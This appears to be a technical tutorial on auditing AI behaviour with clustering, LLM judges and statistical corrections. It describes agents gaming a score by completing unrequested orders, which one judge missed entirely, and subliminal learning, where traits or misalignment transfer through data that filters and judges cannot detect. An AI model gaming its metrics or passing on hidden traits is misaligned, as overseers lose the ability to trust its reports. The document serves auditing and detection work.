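| Transcripts | Invented programming sessions, about 26 messages each | Real runs on public benchmarks | One simulated task, at most 30 actions |
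| Hacks | 54 types | Many types, often several steps combined | Two, both described to the judge |
| Honest runs | Written to be hard to recognise as honest | Other runs from the same set of tasks | Mostly failures |
| Result | Macro F1 of 45% singly, 63% in groups | Accuracy of 36% | AUC of 0.80 |

In Kezendirane's task, the log contains every action and the judge has clear criteria for cheating. In a real benchmark, the judge may be unable to tell whether a file was off limits or whether an edit affected the score. LLM judges did very well on EvilGenie, a benchmark of unambiguous programming problems that Kezendirane cites. Judges seem fairly reliable when the rules are clear and the evidence is in the transcript. The three measures also aren't interchangeable, so we can't use the scores to rank the methods.

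Kezendirane also tested a trick that no prompt or rule mentioned. An agent that has completed two of four required orders scores 50 per cent, but it can raise its score to 4/6, or 67 per cent, by adding two unrelated orders to the list and completing them. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs, even with the general definition of manipulation. Llama, given the complete log and the prompt that listed only two tricks, flagged all 25 of these runs and none of 25 honest ones. However, all its explanations wrongly described the agent as having removed orders.

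However, across four combinations of prompt and evidence, 82 of Gemini's 100 explanations mentioned the extra work. Clustering them would probably have revealed a large group of agents completing orders that nobody had asked for, which an auditor who only counted Gemini's verdicts would have missed. Kezendirane didn't try this, but these explanations are a good reason to cluster what a judge describes as well as what it flags.

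## Checking that a reported pattern is real

Suppose a run on 100,000 conversations returns 1,000 clusters, and one of them has the title "Assistant agrees with false medical claims". The title could be wrong, the cluster could disappear in a second run, or the behaviour could be just as common in the rest of the corpus. An auditor can check for these errors in the following order:

1. Read texts from inside and outside the cluster.
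2. Repeat the clustering.
3. Measure the described behaviour on texts that played no part in finding it.
4. Measure it in the same way on a control corpus.
5. Have people confirm a sample of the results.

These checks show whether the behaviour exists and how common it is. Finding its cause requires a further experiment, such as retraining the model without the suspect data.

### Reading members and non-members

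The auditor should read about 20 random members of the cluster and 20 of the nearest non-members, preferably before seeing the cluster's title, because people who have seen a title tend to notice whatever fits it. If the assistant agrees with false claims just as often outside the cluster, the cluster is probably about medicine and the fault is general.

Checking 20 random members of a cluster is enough to catch a very bad title. If only half of the cluster's members fitted the title, the chance that all 20 would fit is about one in a million. But if 90 per cent fitted, all 20 would fit 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), so a small sample can't show that a title is precise.

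*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of reading into a fixed procedure. A person reads seven documents from a topic and its 15 main keywords, then writes a label. Next, the person rates how well seven other documents fit that label, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of these are typical of the topic, others are only loosely related, and one unrelated document serves as a control. Finally, the person ranks the documents by how well they represent the label.

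The researchers measured agreement between people with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For the ratings, α was 0.80 for groups based on Wikipedia's own categories, 0.55 to 0.71 for topics that three topic models found in Wikipedia articles, and 0.31 to 0.37 for topics in US Congress bills. The researchers interpret low agreement as a sign of a poor topic, since people could do the task when the groups were good. This is convincing for Wikipedia but less so for the bills, which are harder to read and for which the researchers had no comparable reference groups.

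People can also find a sensible name for a meaningless cluster. For this reason, Miller and Alexander included random clusters in their review. They also let reviewers answer "None" if no name fit. They measured naming consistency as the share of reviewers who used the most common word, so if 26 of 39 reviewers used "conservative", the consistency would be 0.67. But all the biographies they clustered came from people who had tweeted about Donald Trump, so even a random cluster might consistently get a political name. They therefore also measured how much a cluster's word frequencies differed from those of the most similar other cluster.

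*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) has a more direct test of whether two topics are distinct. In its "Topic Word Mixing" task, people judge whether a set of words comes from one topic or two. An auditor could run the same test on conversations from neighbouring clusters and, if readers can't recognise a mixture, merge the clusters before counting anything.

### Repeating the clustering

To compare two runs, an auditor can use the adjusted Rand index, which earlier sections used to compare clusters with known labels. It counts pairs of texts. Let A be the number of pairs that share a cluster in the first run, B the number in the second, S the number in both, and N the number of all possible pairs. The index is

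ARI = (S − E) / (M − E), with E = AB / N and M = (A + B) / 2

E is the number of shared pairs expected by chance for clusters of these sizes, and M is the number that would give a perfect score.

Suppose the first run groups six texts as {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and the second groups them as {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}. There are 15 possible pairs. The first run puts 3 + 3 = 6 of them together and the second 1 + 6 = 7. Four pairs are together in both runs: 1–2, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6. So E = 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, M = 6.5, and

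ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32

The two runs disagree about only one text, but in such a small example one text affects many of the pairs. Without the adjustment for chance, the score would be 0.67, because the runs agree on 10 of the 15 pairs (four together and six apart).

A method can get perfect purity by giving every document its own label, as Li and colleagues point out, but its adjusted Rand index would then be 0.

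An auditor can test whether the cluster depends on the particular sample by clustering two overlapping samples and calculating the index on the texts they share. This is better than changing only the algorithm's random starting point, which shows little about the effect of the sample. The next step is to try another embedding and a different number of clusters.

The index can stay high even if the suspicious cluster disappears in the second run. In a corpus of 10,000 texts with clusters of about 100, a cluster of 20 contributes only 190 of the roughly 495,000 within-cluster pairs, too few to visibly affect the index. The auditor should also find the cluster in the second run that overlaps most with the suspicious one and calculate their Jaccard similarity, counting shared texts instead of shared latents. In the six-text example, this is 2/3 for {1,2,3} and 3/4 for {4,5,6}.

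A stable cluster can still have the wrong description. Suppose 100 users paste the same leaflet into their questions about medicines. The leaflet makes their conversations very similar, so every run will group them. If the assistant agrees with a false claim in 15 of them, the language model that writes the cluster's title may mention this because it is the most striking thing in the sample. Repeating the run will then reproduce both the cluster and the exaggerated title. The cluster recurs because of the leaflet, so the auditor still has to measure how often the behaviour named in the title occurs.

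### Clio's reconstruction test

Repeated runs show whether a method gives consistent results. To test whether Clio's results are also correct, Tamkin and colleagues ran it on invented conversations with known topics. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning and philosophical questions. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful divided these into narrower subjects and wrote user prompts for each, varying the length, tone and language. Claude then continued the conversations as if with a real user. This produced 19,476 transcripts, spread evenly over 15 languages.

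Clio summarised the transcripts and clustered the summaries without access to the categories. The researchers then gave it the 20 category names and had it assign each cluster to the best match. By this measure, 94 per cent of the transcripts ended up in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

| Language | Accuracy | Language | Accuracy | Language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
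| English | 95.4% | French | 94.2% | Armenian | 93.9% |
| Ukrainian | 95.2% | Russian | 94.1% | Arabic | 93.9% |
| Spanish | 95.0% | Hindi | 94.1% | Afrikaans | 93.7% |
| Japanese | 94.4% | Portuguese | 94.1% | Turkish | 93.5% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 94.2% | Catalan | 94.1% | Georgian | 92.7% |

Each language had between 1,243 and 1,357 transcripts. The 2.7-point gap between English and Georgian is about three standard errors if the transcripts are independent, so it may be real, but it is too small to matter for most audits.

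Accuracy was 84 per cent on 19,488 invented conversations about 18 harmful topics. The researchers attribute the errors to Claude's evasiveness and to overlap between categories, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

The 94 per cent figure shows that Clio's summaries, embeddings and clusters preserve broad topics well in every language tested. It probably overstates accuracy on real conversations, for several reasons. Claude wrote each transcript about one subject, whereas real users change the subject or give only part of the context. Claude models also wrote the summaries, and a model can probably summarise text from related models easily. Each category had roughly 970 transcripts, so the test provides little evidence about rare topics. Finally, an auditor doesn't have a list of the correct categories to give Clio.

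The researchers also ran Clio without the list, but judged those results by eye. Most were sensible. For example, the largest group of conversations from the academic cheating category got the title "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection". But the next largest was about unethical research and falsified results.

Perfect topic accuracy, like an accurate title, wouldn't show that Clio can find misconduct by the model. If Claude recommended insecure code in 20 of the roughly 970 conversations about software, Clio could still score perfectly on topic accuracy without mentioning it. The harmful topics don't solve this, because they describe what the user asked for, not whether Claude helped. A suitable test would be to plant a known fault in the model's responses, as Jiang and colleagues planted unusual correlations in a corpus, and check whether it appears in any cluster description.

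### Why the test needs fresh texts

With 1,000 clusters, some will look suspicious by chance. Suppose the assistant agrees with false claims in 10 per cent of conversations on every topic, and each cluster has 100 conversations. Most clusters will have around 10 cases, but about two will have 20 or more. An auditor who sorts the clusters by rate will see these first and may conclude that the fault is twice as common there. In 100 new conversations from each of these clusters, the rate would probably be about 10 per cent.

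One remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 per cent for 1,000 clusters. A cluster of 100 conversations would then need at least 24 cases to count as unusual. The auditor can instead pick the ten most suspicious clusters in one half of the corpus and test only those on the other half. The threshold is then 0.5 per cent, and 19 cases in 100 conversations from the second half are enough.

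Fresh texts also help because an exploratory analysis involves more tests than anyone can count. The auditor has usually tried several facets, numbers of clusters and wordings of the description, and kept the most interesting result. No formula can correct for unrecorded choices, but the test is still fair if it uses texts that played no part in them.

The auditor should fix the cluster centres, the description and the judge's instructions before opening the second half of the corpus, then assign each new text to its nearest centre. The auditor should also split the corpus by user rather than by conversation. Otherwise one person's near-identical conversations will end up in both halves, and a pattern found in the first half will reappear in the second even if it comes only from that person.

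### When most of a judge's flags are wrong

The auditor will probably use an LLM judge to measure the behaviour on thousands of fresh texts. The judge's sensitivity is the percentage of texts showing the behaviour that are flagged, and its false-alarm rate is the percentage of texts not showing it that are flagged. Suppose the sensitivity is 95 per cent, the false-alarm rate is 2 per cent, and the behaviour occurs in 0.1 per cent of 100,000 texts.

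| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flags, about 4.5 per cent, are correct. An auditor who used the share of flagged texts as the rate of the behaviour would report 2.1 per cent, about 21 times the true rate.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest deals with this problem. The company estimates every day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. If θ is the true rate, r the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the measured rate is

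m = rθ + f(1 − θ)

When θ is 0.1 per cent, about half the flags are wrong even if the false-alarm rate is only 0.1 per cent. Pinterest therefore writes its judge's prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum. In the example above, perfect sensitivity would add only five correct flags, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2 per cent would remove about 1,800 wrong ones.

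The same judge is much more reliable in a cluster where the behaviour is common. If 30 per cent of the cluster's texts show the behaviour, about 95 per cent of the flags are correct (0.285 / 0.299). This assumes the false-alarm rate stays at 2 per cent, which is optimistic because the cluster's other texts are likely to resemble the ones that show the behaviour. Pinterest's experts find that its judge's false positives are rarely harmless content and usually come close to breaking the rules.

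### Correcting the rate with human labels

If people label some of the texts, the auditor can estimate r and f and solve the equation for the true rate:

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

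SE = √[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/n₁] / (r − f)

where n is the number of texts the judge rated, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of human-labelled texts without and with the behaviour.

Suppose the judge flags 12 per cent of 10,000 texts. In the human-labelled set, it flags 180 of 200 texts with the behaviour (r = 0.90) and 10 of 200 without it (f = 0.05). The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4.9 to 11.6 per cent. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 11.4 to 12.6 per cent and exclude the corrected rate.

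Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 texts without the behaviour. Using 300 texts without it and 100 with it reduces the margin of error from 3.4 points to 2.8. Lee and colleagues recommend first labelling a pilot set of about ten texts of each kind to decide how to divide the rest.

The auditor cannot take the texts with the behaviour from those the judge flagged, because the judge's sensitivity on those is 100 per cent by definition. At a rate of 8.2 per cent, finding 200 cases in a random sample means labelling about 2,400 texts. Those labels alone would give the rate to within about 1.1 points, so a single measurement would not need the judge. The judge is worth using when the auditor can reuse the estimates of r and f, for example in daily measurements like Pinterest's.

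Reusing estimates of the judge's error rates is safe only if those rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that, in one setting where the labelled texts come from a different distribution than the audited ones, the correction remains unbiased while some more precise methods become biased. But this can't hold if the judge makes more mistakes on the new kind of text. Dobi and colleagues warn about that case, and estimate r and f on texts sampled in the same way as the texts they measure.

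The correction is nearly useless for very rare behaviours. With 2,000 labelled texts that don't show the behaviour, an estimated false-alarm rate of 2 per cent has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, three times the true rate of 0.1 per cent in the earlier example. Having people read a random sample of the flagged texts works much better. If 9 of 200 flags are correct, multiplying that share (0.045) by the flag rate (2.09 per cent) and dividing by the sensitivity (0.95) gives an estimate of about 0.1 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.03 points. This method still relies on a good estimate of the sensitivity.

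A judge that misses most defects makes the measured rate too low. If it catches only a fifth of them and never raises a false alarm, a measured rate of 10 per cent means a true rate of 50 per cent. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a judge on agents that handle customers' transactions. In one set of conversations, the judge reported no defects where human reviewers confirmed 23. No formula can recover the true rate from a measured rate of zero.

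A model's labels can overstate or understate how common a pattern is, so auditors have to measure the error. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) searched 2,977 police incident logs for signs that people were vulnerable. The model was oversensitive, and correcting its labels with human reviews lowered the estimated rate for every type of vulnerability. The uncertainty intervals stayed wide for the rarer types.

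The human labels contain errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that r and f therefore measure the judge's agreement with a person rather than with the truth. An auditor who knows the people's error rates can make a similar correction, but it assumes that the people and the judge make mistakes independently. That is doubtful for texts that are hard for everyone, such as sarcastic ones.

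### Comparing with a control corpus

A control corpus should resemble the audited one in everything except the suspected cause. For example, to check whether a new model agrees with false medical claims more often than the previous one, the auditor can give both models the same prompts and run the same judge on both sets of responses with the model names hidden.

The control can also show when the judge raises false alarms because of the subject. If the judge flags 12 per cent of the new model's medical answers and 11 per cent of answers that doctors have written and checked, most of the flags are probably wrong. Without the control, the audit could easily mistake a fault in the judge for a fault in the model.

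A control doesn't make a poor judge suitable for rare behaviours. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 2.09 per cent of the texts, and it would flag 2.00 per cent of a corpus without the behaviour. With 100,000 texts in each corpus, the difference of 0.09 percentage points is only 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Having people confirm a sample

People should read a random sample of the flagged texts, mixed with unflagged ones so that they can't guess the judge's verdict. If they confirm all 60 flags in a sample of 60, the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that more than 95 per cent of all the flags are right (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). At least two people should read each text independently, since disagreement may mean that the description is too vague to apply.

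Dobi and colleagues use the majority vote of three people to validate a new measurement. When a rate suddenly rises, they rerun the judge on the same content and send the flags that contribute most to the increase to policy experts. An auditor could check a surprising cluster the same way, starting with the texts that would change the conclusion if the judge were wrong about them.

### Automatic scores and human judgement

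Reading is slow, so researchers have long looked for a score to replace it. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) tested the usual score of the time, how well a topic model predicts the words in unseen documents. They fitted three kinds of model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, then gave people two tasks.

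In word intrusion, people see a topic's five most probable words plus one from another topic, and pick the odd one out. In topic intrusion, they see the beginning of a document and four topics, and pick the topic that doesn't belong. For one topic with the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican", 87.5 per cent of people chose "taxis" as the intruder, but the model had put "taxis" in that topic. The correlated topic model usually predicted unseen documents best, but people found its topics the least coherent.

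Researchers then adopted coherence scores based on NPMI, the measure of association used in an earlier section. Here it measures how often a topic's main words occur near each other in a large reference corpus. These scores agreed with people's judgements of the topic models of the time, and human evaluation went out of use. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) reviewed 40 papers on newer, neural topic models and found that none had people judge the topics. Only ten named their reference corpus, although the score depends on it.

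In a comparison of LDA with two neural models, the automatic score favoured one model in cases where people's ratings and word intrusion results showed no clear winner. The examples suggest that rare technical words raise the score because they seldom occur apart from each other. A topic with the words "spore", "basidia", "spores", "mycologist" and "hyphae" scored 0.456, while one with "album", "band", "music", "song" and "released" scored 0.285, although most people would recognise the second topic at least as easily.

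In the later *ProxAnn* study, Hoyle and colleagues had language models follow the same reading procedure as people. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of topics from best to worst matched people's ranking. The measure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. "Ratings" and "order" refer to the two ways people judged the documents.

| Method | Wikipedia, ratings | Bills, ratings | Wikipedia, order | Bills, order |
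|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI | −0.15 | 0.01 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.35 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| One person against the others | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

NPMI was useless for ranking these topics. The better language models did about as well as one person, but that is a low standard for the bills, where people barely agreed with each other. The figures come from 24 topics per corpus and have standard deviations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so they don't show which of the better models is best.

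The models did better at judging single documents. Most of the larger models passed a test of whether a model can replace a randomly chosen annotator, though the test includes a small allowance in the model's favour. This result is more relevant to an auditor, because checking a cluster mainly means deciding whether particular texts fit its description.

Two papers give no reason to trust a single automatic score. *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026), which examined topics that change over time, found that the relation between a traditional coherence score and human judgement varied greatly between models and corpora. In *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026), language models rated topics directly and also did the word-intrusion task, and the two resulting scores correlated at only 0.51 to 0.68 across 90 topic models per corpus.

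### Whether language models can replace people

The main argument for replacing human reviewers is that they can't read enough. Dobi and colleagues report that their judge made labelling about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review, with decisions of comparable quality. Without the judge, they could not measure violations every day. Tamkin and colleagues add that human review exposes private conversations to strangers and can distress the reviewers.

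Miller and Alexander had 39 reviewers name a set of clusters and had ChatGPT name the same clusters 39 times. They found good agreement between the two sets of names. They argue that people and ChatGPT both have biases, so human labels shouldn't automatically be treated as correct.

Most of this evidence concerns topics, and the evidence for more interpretive work is weaker. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared human and automatic ratings of several models' answers and found a rank correlation of 0.60, with a p-value of 0.28. These figures are consistent with a comparison of only five models, so the correlation could easily be due to chance. The automatic ratings also differed from the human ones by an average of 0.91 points on a five-point scale. The combined automatic score excluded the measures that were negatively related to the human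 ratings, which probably made the agreement look better than it was.

Hoyle and colleagues list further limits of their result. Their language models replace only one person, so they miss disagreement among several people, which is a strong sign of a bad cluster. The people in their study were crowdworkers rather than experts, and all the texts were in English.

There is a strong case for having models do most of the reading, but not for removing people altogether. An auditor can let a model rate every text if people define the fault, label a random sample of fresh texts without seeing the model's ratings, and, when the fault is rare, read the flagged texts themselves. For an ordinary topic, a few dozen labels may be enough. People should read the actual texts before accusing a model of misconduct or removing a user's account.

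## What clustering misses

The checks in the previous section test whether reported patterns are real, so they can't reveal a fault that the audit missed. An audit can miss a fault that is rare, spread thinly across many topics, or impossible to recognise from the text.

The strength of the evidence from an empty result depends on how often the method misses the fault in question. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that a corpus contains a fault, and the method misses such faults 80 per cent of the time. After finding nothing, the auditor should still put the chance at 44 per cent (0.8 / 1.8). If the method missed only 10 per cent, the figure would fall to 9 per cent (0.1 / 1.1). Planting faults gives an estimate of the miss rate, but only for faults that resemble the planted ones. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent, partly because someone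 could split a harmful task into subtle requests to several different models.

### Rare behaviours

Suppose 3 of a cluster's 100 members show a behaviour, and the model that describes the cluster reads 20 members at random. The chance that all three are among the 80 unread members is

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) ≈ 0.51

so about half the time the model has no chance of mentioning the behaviour. With the 50 members that Clio uses, the figure falls to 12 per cent. But the model will see only one or two cases on average, and Clio's prompt asks for a name that reflects most of the members "rather than reflecting only one or two". Claude would be following its instructions if it left the behaviour out. An auditor looking for rare faults should instead ask for anything unusual that a few members share.

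Minimum cluster sizes make rare behaviours even harder to find. If an auditor samples one conversation in 100 and keeps only clusters with at least 20 members, a behaviour needs about 2,000 cases in the full log to have an even chance of appearing, assuming all the sampled cases fall into the same cluster. Anthropic drops Clio's minimum sizes, which protect privacy, when it searches for misuse. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for rare but possibly very consequential patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

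Reading random texts puts a known limit on how common a fault can be. If an auditor reads n random texts and finds no cases, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, because (1 − 3/n)^n ≈ e^−3 ≈ 0.05. For 1,000 texts the limit is 0.3 per cent, or 30,000 cases in a log of 10 million conversations. Once someone has named the fault, an automated judge can lower the limit by checking many more texts. If a judge that catches half the cases checks 100,000 random texts, and people reject all its flags, the limit is 3 / (100,000 × 0.5), or 600 cases in 10 million. A clustering run gives no such limit unless the auditor knows how often it misses the fault.

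### Behaviours spread over many topics

Clustering can also miss a common behaviour that is spread evenly across topics. Suppose an auditor sorts 100,000 conversations by topic into 1,000 clusters of 100, and the assistant flatters the user in 3 per cent of conversations on every topic. That makes 3,000 cases, but only about three per cluster. A spam campaign of 100 near-identical conversations would probably get its own cluster, while the flattery, which is 30 times as common, might not appear in any cluster's title. A larger corpus wouldn't help, because the share in each cluster would still be 3 per cent.

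The most direct remedy is to cluster on a facet that describes the behaviour, such as how the assistant responded to the user's opinions. The 3,000 cases could then form about 30 clusters. However, the auditor has to think of the right facet and pay to extract it.

An auditor who has a rough detector can cluster only the texts it flags, or oversample them. If 3,000 of 100,000 conversations contain flattery, and a judge flags 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the others, it flags 2,700 + 1,940 = 4,640 conversations. The share containing flattery rises from 3 to 58 per cent, so the cluster descriptions are likely to mention it. Anthropic similarly clustered conversations that its safety classifiers had flagged, although it was looking for false alarms. A filter for this purpose should be broad. Clio's election filter, for example, accepted conversations that related to US politics "even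 if only loosely".

An auditor who oversamples the texts a detector flags has to reweight the results, as with a stratified sample. Oversampling also can't help find behaviour the detector never flags, and for very rare behaviours most flags will be false alarms.

Searching for outliers helps less with this problem, because a flattering answer about tax will usually lie close to other answers about tax. The search is more useful for finding single texts that are unusual throughout. In this example, the 1 per cent of texts furthest from their cluster centres would be 1,000 texts to read, and many of them would probably be garbled or in mixed languages.

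A control corpus helps find dispersed behaviour because the auditor can compare totals. Suppose the previous model flattered users in 1 per cent of conversations and the new one does so in 3 per cent. In a cluster with 100 conversations from each model, that difference is about one standard error. Over 100,000 conversations from each, it is about 32. This method needs a second, closely matched corpus, and any fault that both models share will cancel out. If the auditor compares SAE features, the result also depends on which latents exist, and Goodfire may have removed many of the harmful ones.

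### Subliminal learning

These remedies assume that a person or model would recognise the fault on reading the right text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues described a case where this fails. A student model picked up a trait from a teacher model by training on data that seemed to have nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

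1. The teacher receives an instruction to love cats and think about them all the time.
2. It continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains more than numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that a model with about 7 billion parameters originally chose cats in 3.1 per cent of its answers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher biased towards cats chose them in 91.1 per cent. A control student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers chose them in 2.9 per cent, so fine-tuning on numbers doesn't itself create the preference. When the biased teacher wrote responses to medical questions instead, its student chose cats in 34.3 per cent. A preference for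 cats is harmless, but students can also inherit misalignment this way, according to Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*.

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. In a toy example, teacher and student each have two weights, w₁ and w₂, which start at 0. A model's preference for cats is w₁, and its output on number prompts is 2w₁ + w₂. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises its w₁ to 1, which also changes its output on number prompts from 0 to 2. The student is then trained to produce 2 on those prompts. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes the student's weights by 0.1 × 2 × (2, 1) = (0.4, 0.2). Its preference for cats has risen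 to 0.4, although it was trained only on numbers.

More generally, let Δ_T be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, J the matrix of how the outputs respond to each weight, and η the learning rate. The student's change is Δ_S ≈ η JᵀJ Δ_T, so

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the preference for cats depended on a different weight, the student could learn the numbers without learning the preference.

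Clustering would give such data an accurate title like "Continue lists of numbers". *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues tried LLM judges and also gave models the data as examples in a prompt, but neither method identified the trait. Hadley and Gultepe analysed activations and found no trace of it either. The gradients did correlate with the trait when the researchers had created the teacher's bias by altering its activations. Adding random noise to the weights of both models made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that accidental connections in the network carry the trait, so number lists from a lion-loving teacher and a tiger-loving teacher need not resemble each other.

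### Conditions for the effect

The effect is less reliable than the 91 per cent suggests. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models with the standard procedure, and no meaningful transfer of a more complex bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers often train instead of the whole model. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

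The system prompt used in testing matters too. In one experiment, a student model trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers with that prompt and 13.0 per cent with an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9 per cent. An auditor who tested the student without the training prompt could easily miss the preference.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) disputes two of the supposed conditions for transfer. It reports transfer when all the weights are trained, and between models that started from different weights. The table shows its results for number lists with small Pythia models. The second column gives the share of students whose preference exceeded that of every control student, and the third gives the median increase among those students.

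| Teacher and student | Exceeded every control | Median increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer does not require a shared starting point, but is much stronger with one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so transfer between different models may be weaker in practice.

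Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. In Pythia, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained, compared with 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Where frequencies carry the trait, comparing them with those of an unbiased model might at least show that the data is unusual. That would probably not be enough for GPT-4.1 nano, where shuffling the numbers across responses sharply reduced the transfer even though it left their overall frequencies unchanged.

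In another form of training, the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each next token. The teacher's preferences transferred to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. An auditor who clustered the text would see only the student's writing and would miss the probabilities that transmitted the preferences.

### Predicting the behaviour before training

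Phantom transfer is a related effect in ordinary prose. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) explains that Draganov and colleagues had a biased teacher model write answers to open-ended prompts, then removed specific mentions of the bias. The bias still passed between model families such as Gemma and GPT. None of the filters the researchers tried reliably detected it, even when the bias was known in advance.

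The February 2026 method in *From Data to Behavior* tries to predict such effects without training. Wang and colleagues average the base model's activations over the last token of every training example, which gives a vector h. They then ask the model a question such as who its favourite leader is, and replace its activations a with

ã = a + αh

where α sets the strength. If the answers shift towards Ronald Reagan, for example, training on the data may have the same effect. The table gives the percentage of answers that named each target, using the model Qwen3-14B.

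| Hidden bias | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are good, the prediction for Reagan is far too low, and the one for New York is in the wrong direction. In a separate test of unsafe answers, the method correctly predicted an increase for all four datasets, but the two with the highest predictions had the smallest increases.

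Wang and colleagues also report the best result across α values from 0 to 8, and an auditor who doesn't know the outcome has no obvious way to choose the value. The method takes about 450 seconds, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 for training, and it predicted the rise for Reagan from only four examples. But every example in that dataset came from the biased source, and the auditor has to name the suspected bias first, as with persona vectors.

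### Dataset embeddings

Clustering compares the texts within a corpus, so a bias that shifts every text slightly in the same direction forms no cluster. Jürß and Liò instead compare each answer a with clean answers to the same prompt q:

Φ(D) = average over D of [φ(a) − average of φ(clean answers to q)]

Here φ is an ordinary text embedding and D is the dataset. The method then finds the 20 terms in a vocabulary whose embeddings are closest to Φ(D).

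Averaging many answers can reveal a bias too weak to detect in any one of them. Suppose a teacher model's bias shifts the embedding of each of its answers by 0.02 in some direction, while individual answers vary in that direction with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of 10,000 independent answers has a standard error of 0.002, so the shift is ten standard errors. If only 1 per cent of the answers came from the biased teacher, the average shift would be a tenth of a standard error, which is too small to detect.

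The next table gives their best results with Sentence-BERT embeddings. A bias counts as found if at least one of the 20 terms is related to it. A false match is a term related to one of the other biases. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines both kinds of error and is 1 for perfect identification and 0 for chance.

| Source of the clean answers | Vocabulary | Biases found | False matches | MCC |
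|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher without its bias | 780 chosen terms | 97% | 7% | 0.83 |
| The teacher without its bias | 50,000 common words | 66% | 0% | 0.78 |
| Two other models | 780 chosen terms | 57% | 11% | 0.46 |
| Two other models | 50,000 common words | 14% | 0% | 0.34 |

This is progress towards discovery, because the auditor doesn't have to name the bias. The results are much better when the auditor knows which model wrote the data, because subtracting a clean version of the same model removes that model's usual style.

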